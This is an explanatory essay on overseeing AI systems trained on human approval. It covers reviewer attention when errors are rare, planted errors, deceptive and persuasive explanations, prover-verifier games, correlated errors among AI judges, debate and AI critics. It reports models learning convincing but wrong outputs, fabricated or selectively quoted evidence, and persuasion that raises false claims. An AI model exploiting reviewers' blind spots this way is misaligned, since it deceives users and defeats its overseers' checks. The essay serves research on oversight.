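The reviewer earns most of the payment without doing anything, because the AI is usually right. The reviewer gains most by choosing effort e = R × p, where R is the payment per correct output and p is the AI's error rate, so an employer who wants effort *e* has to pay R = e/p. If the costs are in dollars, full effort costs the reviewer 50 cents per output. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer then has to pay $8 per correct output when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $80 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

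Yin and colleagues prove that any payment that depends only on observed accuracy must grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, although it may grow more slowly than in this example. That includes more complicated schemes, such as spot checks of ordinary outputs and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers.

This model assumes that full effort finds every error. If full effort finds only a share *s* of them, the same calculation gives R = e/(p × s). When reviewers can recognise only 40% of the errors, the employer must pay two and a half times as much for the same effort, and no payment will make reviewers catch the other 60%.

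Real reviewers also care about their reputation and about doing their job properly. But according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, and an organisation might rationally prefer a less reliable system because people stay more engaged with it. There is some experimental evidence that rewards help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, but that a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward when the two conflicted.

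The rare-error effect and the effort of staying attentive don't depend on how the system was trained, and even an ordinary alarm that rarely fails produces both. Approval-selected errors can make both worse because reviewers judge how often a system fails partly from the failures they notice. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers' mistaken beliefs about an AI system's capability affect their effort. A reviewer who catches a quarter of the errors may think the system fails a quarter as often as it does, and reduce their effort accordingly.

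An invented example puts these effects together:

| | Wrong outputs per 100 | Examined properly | Recognised when examined | Missed errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 90% | 80% | 5.6 |
| Errors become rarer and attention falls | 5 | 60% | 80% | 2.6 |
| The remaining errors are also harder to recognise | 5 | 60% | 40% | 3.8 |
| Attention recovers | 5 | 90% | 40% | 3.2 |

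Training reduces missed errors in every case because the model makes far fewer errors. But after training, restoring reviewers' attention prevents only 0.6 missed errors per 100 outputs, compared with the 1.2 it would have prevented if the remaining errors were as easy to recognise as the original ones.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Real threats are rare, so airports in many countries use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds false images of guns or explosives to the X-rays of passengers' bags. The system tells screeners when they have spotted a false image. Supervisors use the results to monitor screeners and send those who do badly for further training.

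*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. The students found more of the real targets, without more false alarms, when a block of 250 ordinary displays also included 50 with feedback, either scattered through it or grouped in the middle. They also searched slightly longer before deciding that a display had no target (about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8).

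In a second experiment, people looked for two letters, T and O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. When Becker and colleagues tracked people's eyes, they found that planted targets drew attention towards similar shapes but did not make people inspect more of the display. The benefit apparently came from making those targets seem more common, and did not come from the feedback alone. But in a more realistic test, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve detection beyond what screening by two people achieved.

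Planted errors can also limit the cost of paying for attention. Yin and colleagues propose replacing the AI's output with a known wrong one in a small, random share of tasks and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting it. In the simple model above, effort equals the share of planted errors multiplied by the bonus. If 5% of outputs contain planted errors and the bonus is $16, effort is again 0.8, and bonuses cost an average of 64 cents per output, however rare natural errors become. The employer also has to pay to prepare the planted errors, and the scheme stops working if reviewers can tell which tasks contain them before doing any work. Yin and colleagues tested the approach on existing data with reviewers who behaved as the model assumes, so the test does not show how real people would respond.

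Someone has to know about an error before they can plant it, which is a serious weakness with approval-selected errors. Yin and colleagues suggest using altered AI outputs or the AI's past mistakes that people have corrected. The past mistakes are genuine, but they are ones somebody managed to catch. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of planted errors and of the real errors that resemble them, but only 15% of other real errors. If a fifth of the model's real errors resemble the planted ones, reviewers catch 30% of real errors overall, a third of the rate a manager would infer from the planted errors alone.

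Planted errors are more useful for finding out why reviewers miss errors. If reviewers overlook planted errors that are easy to recognise, they are probably not paying attention, and a better bonus or a lighter workload may help. If they catch nearly all of these but an independent audit still finds many errors in the outputs they approved, they are more likely unable to recognise the errors they miss. Errors found in such audits would also be better to plant next time, since reviewers have already missed them.

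### When the checklist becomes part of the reward

Checklists are among the oldest forcing functions, and they work well when the thing being checked doesn't change in response. An aircraft doesn't start failing in other ways because pilots have checked its flaps for years. But when reviewers use the same checklist for every output and developers use the results as a reward, training can shift the model's errors to ones the list doesn't cover.

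A checklist for reviewing a model's lease summaries might ask whether each summary gives the correct rent, states the length of the lease and cites a page for every claim. Training will tend to correct mistakes in the rent, but it won't reward the model for correcting mistakes about repairs, which the checklist leaves out. If reviewers only confirm that each claim has a page number, the model can earn the reward by citing pages that don't support its claims. The fixed pair of easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment had a similar effect.

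A checklist can still be useful under these conditions. A tenant benefits from a summary that states the rent correctly even if it is still wrong about repairs, and removing known faults reduces the total number of errors unless others take their place. However, a rising checklist score is not evidence about faults that are not on the list.

Developers can also check some outputs more thoroughly than others. In Case B, judges approved 80% of correct outputs and 90% of subtly wrong ones, so training eventually replaced correct answers with wrong ones. If a thorough check that always reaches the right verdict replaces the ordinary judgment for a randomly chosen share *v* of the outputs, approval of correct outputs becomes 0.8 × (1 − v) + v, and approval of subtly wrong ones becomes 0.9 × (1 − v). Correct outputs have the higher approval rate once *v* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Thoroughly checking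 one output in ten would therefore be just enough for training to favour correct answers. At one in five, the approval rates would be 84% for correct outputs and 72% for subtly wrong ones.

Although no real check is always right, this calculation shows that reviewers can change what training rewards without examining every output thoroughly. They do have to choose unpredictably which outputs to examine thoroughly. If they always examine medical answers thoroughly and legal ones quickly, a model can learn to be accurate in medicine and merely convincing in law, much as Williams and colleagues' models learned to treat susceptible users differently. Rotating among many checks also won't catch an error that none of them can detect.

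## Do explanations help when the system is rewarded for being convincing?

An explanation can help people check an answer, or it can just make the answer more appealing. Designers who add explanations usually hope they will help people check answers and learn when to trust a system. But training on approval favours any explanation that gets an answer accepted, whether or not it helped anyone check it.

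### Explanations can make people accept right and wrong advice alike

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a weakness in earlier research on explanations. Several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice, but in almost every case the system would have done better still on its own. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, including an explanation with no useful content.

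Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

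People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In a pilot study, explanations misled people less when they highlighted the evidence for both possible verdicts. When they highlighted evidence for only one, a reader could stop at a favourable first sentence and miss the complaint at the end.

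These systems were not trained to win over the participants, but the result matters for systems that are. The invented judge from the first section accepted 72 of 80 correct outputs and 6 of 20 wrong ones, giving the right verdict on 86 of the 100. Suppose explanations lead this judge to accept 76 of the correct outputs and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge still gives 86 right verdicts, but approval rises from 78 to 86 outputs and the catch rate falls from 70% to 50%. Sensitivity hardly changes (d′ goes from about 1.8 to 1.6), so the judge has mainly become more willing to accept outputs. A developer who trains on approval would keep these explanations and reward more of them.

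### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Some explanations leave little room for persuasion. Suppose a system claims that 8,633 is not a prime number. Someone who checks this by dividing by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5 and so on) will not find a factor until the 24th attempt. If the system explains that 8,633 is 89 × 97, a single multiplication confirms the claim. This kind of explanation can convince a person who does the multiplication only if it is true, so rewarding the system for convincing that person amounts to rewarding it for being right.

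Most explanations save much less work. For the paralegal with three minutes per lease, a note that the break clause depends on a condition on page 40 could cut an hour's reading to a minute. A fluent paragraph about why the clause is straightforward would save none of that reading, but would make it seem less necessary. An explanation can help a busy judge catch errors if it makes checking the answer quicker than working it out unaided, and if the judge then does the check.

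### Explanations written to mislead

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how much more convincing a false verdict is when it comes with a false explanation. Each of their 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise the rating. About half of the 23,840 observations were on news headlines and half on trivia. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it. About half of the feedback was deceptive. For the deceptive explanations, the researchers used GPT-3, an early language model, to write reasons why true statements were false and false ones true, and kept the more coherent reasons.

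A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. These explanations also made people doubt true headlines more than verdicts alone did. Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less susceptible. Those who thought they knew a lot about a headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline that came with a deceptive explanation.

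Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty or emotional content may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that when people already lean towards the truth, their ratings have less room to change in response to an honest explanation that agrees with them.

Participants did notice some bad reasoning. They believed false headlines less when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true, although there was no significant effect of this kind for true headlines. False premises are harder to notice, as one of the paper's examples illustrates. The paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Its deceptive explanation for this item is that the box is bright orange so that searchers can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. Each author had checked the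 explanations for accuracy, but the error remained. It concerns a trivia item, so it does not affect the results for headlines.

*Being Trustworthy is Not Enough* (Banovic, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examines how an untrustworthy AI system can deceive its users and gain their trust. Experiments with deliberately misleading systems can show what people are vulnerable to, but not how often ordinary training produces explanations that exploit those vulnerabilities, because the researchers built the deception in.

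### Choosing the replies that change minds

Persuasion experiments come closer to a training process, because some of them select outputs by their effect on people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims using an AI model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

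In one part of the study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, they then used best-of-n sampling, as Gao and colleagues had, to pick the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates.

Selecting replies with a reward model increased the average change of opinion by 2.32 points for two openly available models and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. A small model that could run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points in persuasion on average, possibly because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from.

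The loss of accuracy seems to have been a side effect. Models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But when they told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Rewarding persuasion can therefore increase false claims even if the reward doesn't favour them, as long as people don't penalise false claims when they hear them.

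When the researchers instead trained the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points, but persuasion did not significantly improve.

A comparison between two commercial versions of GPT-4o is more worrying, but harder to interpret. The March 2025 version changed opinions by 3.50 points more than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI had not set out to make it better at political persuasion. The experiment shows that ordinary changes in a developer's training can come with large changes in persuasiveness and accuracy, but outsiders can't tell whether training on human approval caused them.

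### AI against expert persuaders

A later series of experiments suggests why listeners resisted so little. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

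The debaters moved people's opinions 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI model gave about 15 pence more, on average, than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

Much of the AI models' advantage in the debates apparently came from how much they wrote. A model wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than coached debaters. Across 13 conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of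 accurate claims. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments by Lin and colleagues in the US, Canada and Poland in which AI also persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Listeners could hardly tell when a persuader's facts were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Their feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Rewarding a system for explanations that people find informative would therefore do little to discourage false details.

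These experiments are limited evidence about reviewers. Nobody asked the participants to look for errors, and they did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Political opinions also differ from judgments about whether an answer is correct. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information but did not train them to do so. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters less for reviewers, whose approval has to last only until they click "accept".

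Looking up a few claims is more reliable than trusting an impression, but it can still miss an important error. Suppose 7 of the 37 claims in a long explanation are wrong. A reviewer who looks up three claims at random has a 48% chance of finding at least one of the errors. But if the conclusion depends on only one of the wrong claims, the reviewer has just an 8% chance of checking that claim. In a longer explanation, the same three checks are even less likely to include it, even if the overall accuracy is no worse.

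### Training for answers that are easy to check

Developers could try to reward explanations for being checkable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They used two language models, a large *prover* that writes solutions and a much smaller *verifier* that estimates whether a solution is correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in its "sneaky" role, it should write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

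Training alternates between the two models. In each round, the researchers first train a verifier on solutions from earlier provers, using the known answers to label them right or wrong. They then train the prover against this verifier. In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem:

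| | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, V′ above zero | +V′ | −V′ |
| Incorrect solution, V′ above zero | −V′ | +V′ |
| Any solution, V′ zero or below | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover is rewarded for being convincing only when it is right. The sneaky prover is trained to find errors that the verifier misses, and these errors are then used to train the next verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Each person saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training. They discarded the verdicts of four people who seemed to be guessing, and collected almost 16,000 in all.

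For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility* also describes a prover trained only to reach the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long, repetitive and eventually almost unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones. Rewarding correctness instead of approval removes the incentive to be convincing, but it does not reward clarity, so people may be unable to find the errors that remain.

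Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they could check its solutions about as well as they had checked the original model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than a prover trained only on correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the figures as about 60% of problems solved, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness.

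The evidence about convincing errors is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people judged solutions from each training round in order over about a month, so they may have improved with practice or become tired. They became worse at recognising the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct, and people did not become significantly better at judging its solutions. They describe the pilot as potentially flawed, but it is the study's only human evidence comparing a reward for convincing correct answers with a reward for convincing answers of any kind, which is the comparison that matters most for approval training.

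The game also needs known answers to train the verifier and to decide which role a solution fits. It therefore works best where developers already have an alternative to human approval. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be clear on many kinds of problems with known answers would also be clear on problems without them, but they did not test this.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by training a solver only to get answers right, then training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%. Their own version of the original game, with the same small models, got 22.3%.

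This preserves accuracy, but the translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, so about 43 of every 100 rewritten solutions end in a wrong answer. Kim and Lee noticed that the rewritten solutions were generally shorter and better organised, but they did not test whether people could judge them more accurately. Tidier writing might make the mistakes easier to spot or more convincing.

### Can the judge confirm the parts independently?

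A practical test for any explanation is whether the judge can confirm its parts in a way the system does not control. The judge who multiplies 89 by 97 can do this, but a reader who decides that an argument sounds expert cannot, because the system that wrote the argument also controls how it sounds.

The test can be applied to quotations. Suppose a model's summary of a lease tells a tenant, "You can leave after three years", and quotes clause 12: "The Tenant may terminate this Lease on the third anniversary of the Start Date." A simple program can search the lease for these words, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks, and report in a fraction of a second whether they occur. If they don't, the model has invented or altered the quotation. This would catch one kind of fabricated evidence that Wen and colleagues found in their trained model's arguments.

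The check is independent only if the reviewer controls each step. The program has to search the reviewer's own copy of the lease, because a copy supplied by the model could contain the same mistake. The program also has to do the search itself, because a note from the model saying that it has verified the quotation is just another claim to check. Finally, it should limit what the model can leave out of a quotation, since an ellipsis could hide a condition such as "with the Landlord's consent".

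An exact quotation can still mislead, because the program confirms only that the words are in the lease, and the model chooses which words to show. Suppose the appendix on page 40 allows the tenant to use clause 12 only after giving six months' written notice and paying all the rent due. If the summary omits these conditions, a tenant who relies on it may stay bound by the lease for years, even though every quoted word is genuine. Danry and colleagues warn about this kind of explanation, which connects correct facts in a misleading way.

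Training can make this gap more important. Suppose that 70 of 100 summaries are correct and have genuine quotations, 15 are wrong and have invented ones, and 15 are wrong and have genuine but misleading ones. If the program rejects every invented quotation and judges accept everything else, one round of selection of the kind described earlier raises accuracy from 70% to about 82%. But the program caught half of the wrong summaries before training and would catch none afterwards, because the wrong summaries that remain, about 18% of the total, all have genuine quotations and would still be marked "Quotation verified".

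The reviewer can narrow the gap by choosing some of the evidence themselves. The same program could find every other passage that mentions clause 12, termination or notice and show these next to the summary, including the condition on page 40, whether or not the model had quoted it. Someone who knows leases would also think to read the definitions. The program would miss a definition that made the "Start Date" the day the builders finish work, because that passage need not mention termination.

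The same reasoning applies to other common parts of an explanation:

| Part of the explanation | Independent route | What it leaves unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Search the reviewer's own copy | Whether other passages change its meaning |
| Calculation | Repeat it in a spreadsheet | Whether the right figures went in |
| Claim that a program works | Run tests the reviewer wrote | Anything those tests don't cover |
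| Statistic with a reference | Find and read the original study | Whether other studies disagree |
| The model's account of how it reached its answer | Usually none | Whether the account is true |

An independent way to check an answer helps only if people use it. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment could have read each beer review to the end, but the highlights may have persuaded some of them that they didn't need to. Designers can avoid relying on people to check by running the quick checks automatically and showing the results, along with what each check did not cover. The model's account of its own reasoning needs the most caution. It may suggest where to look, but a reviewer who cannot confirm any of it has no more evidence for the answer than before.

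## Does a second AI or an opposing argument help the judge?

A reviewer who can't confirm an answer might ask another AI system to check it or to argue the opposite case. Engineers similarly build in redundancy, such as a second pump in case the first fails. The second pump helps to the extent that it fails at different times from the first. If both run on the same power supply, a power cut stops both.

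Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same errors. The same arithmetic applies to an operator and an alarm.

AI systems may well be closer to the second figure. Bowkis and colleagues worry about shared training in AI research agents, and it affects checkers too. If two models learned from the same text or the same reward model, the second may approve an answer for the same reason the first produced it.

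### How often do AI systems make the same mistake?

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Each of these questions had ten possible answers, so if the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

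Using a better model or one from another company does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. It also found that two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

A majority vote does not help much either when models share their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so someone who knew which model to believe each time could do better than the vote, which discards correct answers held by a minority. A person could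 instead check the questions on which the models disagree, but would miss those that all the models get wrong in the same way.

These multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the agreement, because there are few wrong answers to choose from and examiners often write one to be tempting. But AI judges that assess other models' outputs also tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in juries made up of one kind of model. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. If two checkers each missed 20% of errors, both would miss about 19% of errors at the first family's correlations and about 15% at the second's. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points when they assumed independence, and by less than one when they included the correlation. Juries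 that mixed families also did worse than independence would predict.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave a jury of three language models cases that one automatic judge had confidently gotten wrong. The jury repeated the wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases. Some of the reference answers may themselves be wrong, which would make correct judgments count as errors. Even so, adding the jury would have given a developer almost no protection against the first judge's worst errors.

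A second checker is therefore best chosen by the share of the first checker's missed errors that it catches. Measuring this share requires correct answers withheld from both checkers, because errors that both miss do not appear in their verdicts.

### Two advisers or one

A second AI system can also give the judge reasons to doubt the first. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that a falsehood is harder to defend than to refute.

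Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the best-known comparison. They used questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used, but hid the story from the judges. The debaters could read it, and a program marked each of their quotations as verified if it matched the text exactly. The debaters argued for three rounds, and the transcripts had the same maximum length in debate and consultancy. The judges' accuracy was:

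| | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human judges did worst when a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts in which judges made mistakes. In consultancy, judges had most often failed to get the adviser to reveal an important quotation. In debate, the debater with the correct answer had usually chosen poor quotations.

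Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive, mainly through best-of-n sampling, in which another model that couldn't see the story picked the argument most likely to persuade a judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when lone advisers were. In debate, the selection helped the side with the correct answer more. Lone advisers gained more from it when they were arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so their arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

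This is the most encouraging result in the debate literature for anyone worried about training on approval, because it suggests that pressure to please a judge can help or harm depending on whether somebody argues back. But the judges in this part of the study were AI models, and the human judges saw only arguments from advisers that were already highly optimised. The judges could also rely on verified quotations, which the debaters couldn't fake. When the researchers removed the quotations, accuracy fell because it became easier to lie for the wrong answer.

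### Does debate still help with newer models?

Part of debate's advantage in that experiment came from showing judges evidence they could not otherwise see. Earlier studies found smaller benefits or none when judges could read everything themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this harder case on programming and logic problems, with AI judges weaker than the debaters. One model proposed a solution and another chose whether to agree with it. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution alone.

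Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the other two pairs, debate made no difference, and the second model was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in these pairs also did less checking of their own when they had a second model's argument. In one pair, the judge had worked through the problem for 67–82% of its correct verdicts without debate, but for only 16–31% with it. These judges were AI models, but people who rely on a colleague's opinion make a similar mistake.

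In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human and AI judges. In the five experiments with people, 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a lone adviser.

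The debate group's improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the comparison between the two groups is less convincing. The debate group started 10 points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, and at that size the difference in final scores could easily be due to chance. With a final accuracy of 57.6% on questions with two possible answers, many verdicts were also still wrong.

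The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had groups of judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges in a group were alike, those who started in the minority gave in more often if they were right than if they were wrong. In more diverse groups the pattern was reversed. This fits the lesson about redundancy, because a group of similar judges may reinforce a mistake that most of them share.

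The assumption that truth is easier to defend may also hold less well as models improve. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for a true claim gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones. It suggests that the advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive, though it considers other explanations. A debater that can make either side sound convincing is a problem for the judge even if its opponent is equally skilled.

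### When the adviser is usually right

In most debate experiments, an adviser or debater is wrong half the time by design. Real advisers are right more often, so people have good reason to defer to them. A useful protocol therefore has to produce more accurate judgments than accepting the model's answer would.

Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to an AI model, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of each person's four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

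In a 2026 paper by Recchia and colleagues, talking to the model made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the model on its own (71% against 75%). People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the questions the model got wrong, however, those who had read both arguments were more accurate. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. An opposing argument should have this effect, but the finding came from an exploratory analysis, one not planned in advance, and the paper's abstract does not mention it.

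The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but the person answered correctly afterwards. In 20, the model simply changed its answer. In another 40, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Contradictions are a less dependable clue when a model was trained like the one in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, because that training made the model's wrong arguments more consistent.

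In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read the model's answer and its reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of questions they might look into, written by the same model. The list did not help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful. Ten other people who did the research without AI also scored 73%.

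Doing their own research made participants more confident in the model's answers even when these were wrong, including in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. They may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the model's reasoning, even parts that the answer did not depend on. A second check by the same person therefore also produces correlated errors, because the first answer influences where that person looks and how they interpret what they find.

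Both protocols were very simple, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. But in the first version of their paper, in 2025, they wrote that they knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had done better than a leading model that chose its own answer and argued for it. Carro and colleagues' comparison is not such a test, because they assigned the lone adviser its answers.

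Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model did better than people or the model alone. On factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one message with the model. Recchia and colleagues think many participants succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. But longer conversations may have been about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove this explanation. The strategy also doesn't explain why people beat the model on a reading test in the same study.

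The strategy would stop working as models improve. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and a person knows the answers to 30. If the person's knowledge is unrelated to which questions the model gets wrong, the person answers those 30 and the model gets 56 of the other 70 right, for a total of 86. If the model already knows everything the person knows, the total is 80, the same as the model's score alone. In neither case does the person have to recognise errors by examining the model's reasoning.

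### Critics that invent faults

A simpler alternative to debate is an AI critic, which reads an output once and lists what may be wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues' *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) and McAleese and colleagues' *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024) found that critics helped people notice flaws in summaries and in code, though the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so the two effects may partly cancel out.

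A single critique may help the judge nearly as much as a whole debate. Judges did about as well when Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds and kept only the second model's opening assessment. In the programming tests, replacing the critic with a second model that also argued for its own solution did not produce the same benefit. The critics in this study mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and seldom invented faults.

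AI checkers can differ greatly in how readily they object. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for ones that reached the right answer by a shortcut. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. According to the paper, GPT-5.2 flagged more when given stricter instructions. The checkers also tended to miss shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves. *SLMJury* (2026) found that when the best small models it tested made a mistake, 60–65% of the time they had accepted a wrong solution rather than rejected a correct one. A checker's total number of errors therefore doesn't show whether it is too lenient or too suspicious.

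Invented faults waste reviewers' time, and when the verdicts become a training reward, they can also lead training to favour wrong outputs. In Case B, judges approve 80% of correct outputs and 90% of subtly wrong ones. Suppose a critic flags 30% of the subtly wrong outputs and invents a fault in 10% of the correct ones, and judges reject whatever it flags. If the flags are unrelated to the judges' own verdicts within each group, approval becomes 72% for correct outputs (0.8 × 0.9) and 63% for subtly wrong ones (0.9 × 0.7). Training would then favour correct outputs, even though the critic misses most of the subtle errors. But if the critic invents faults in 25% of correct outputs, their approval falls to 60%, and training favours the subtly wrong ones again.

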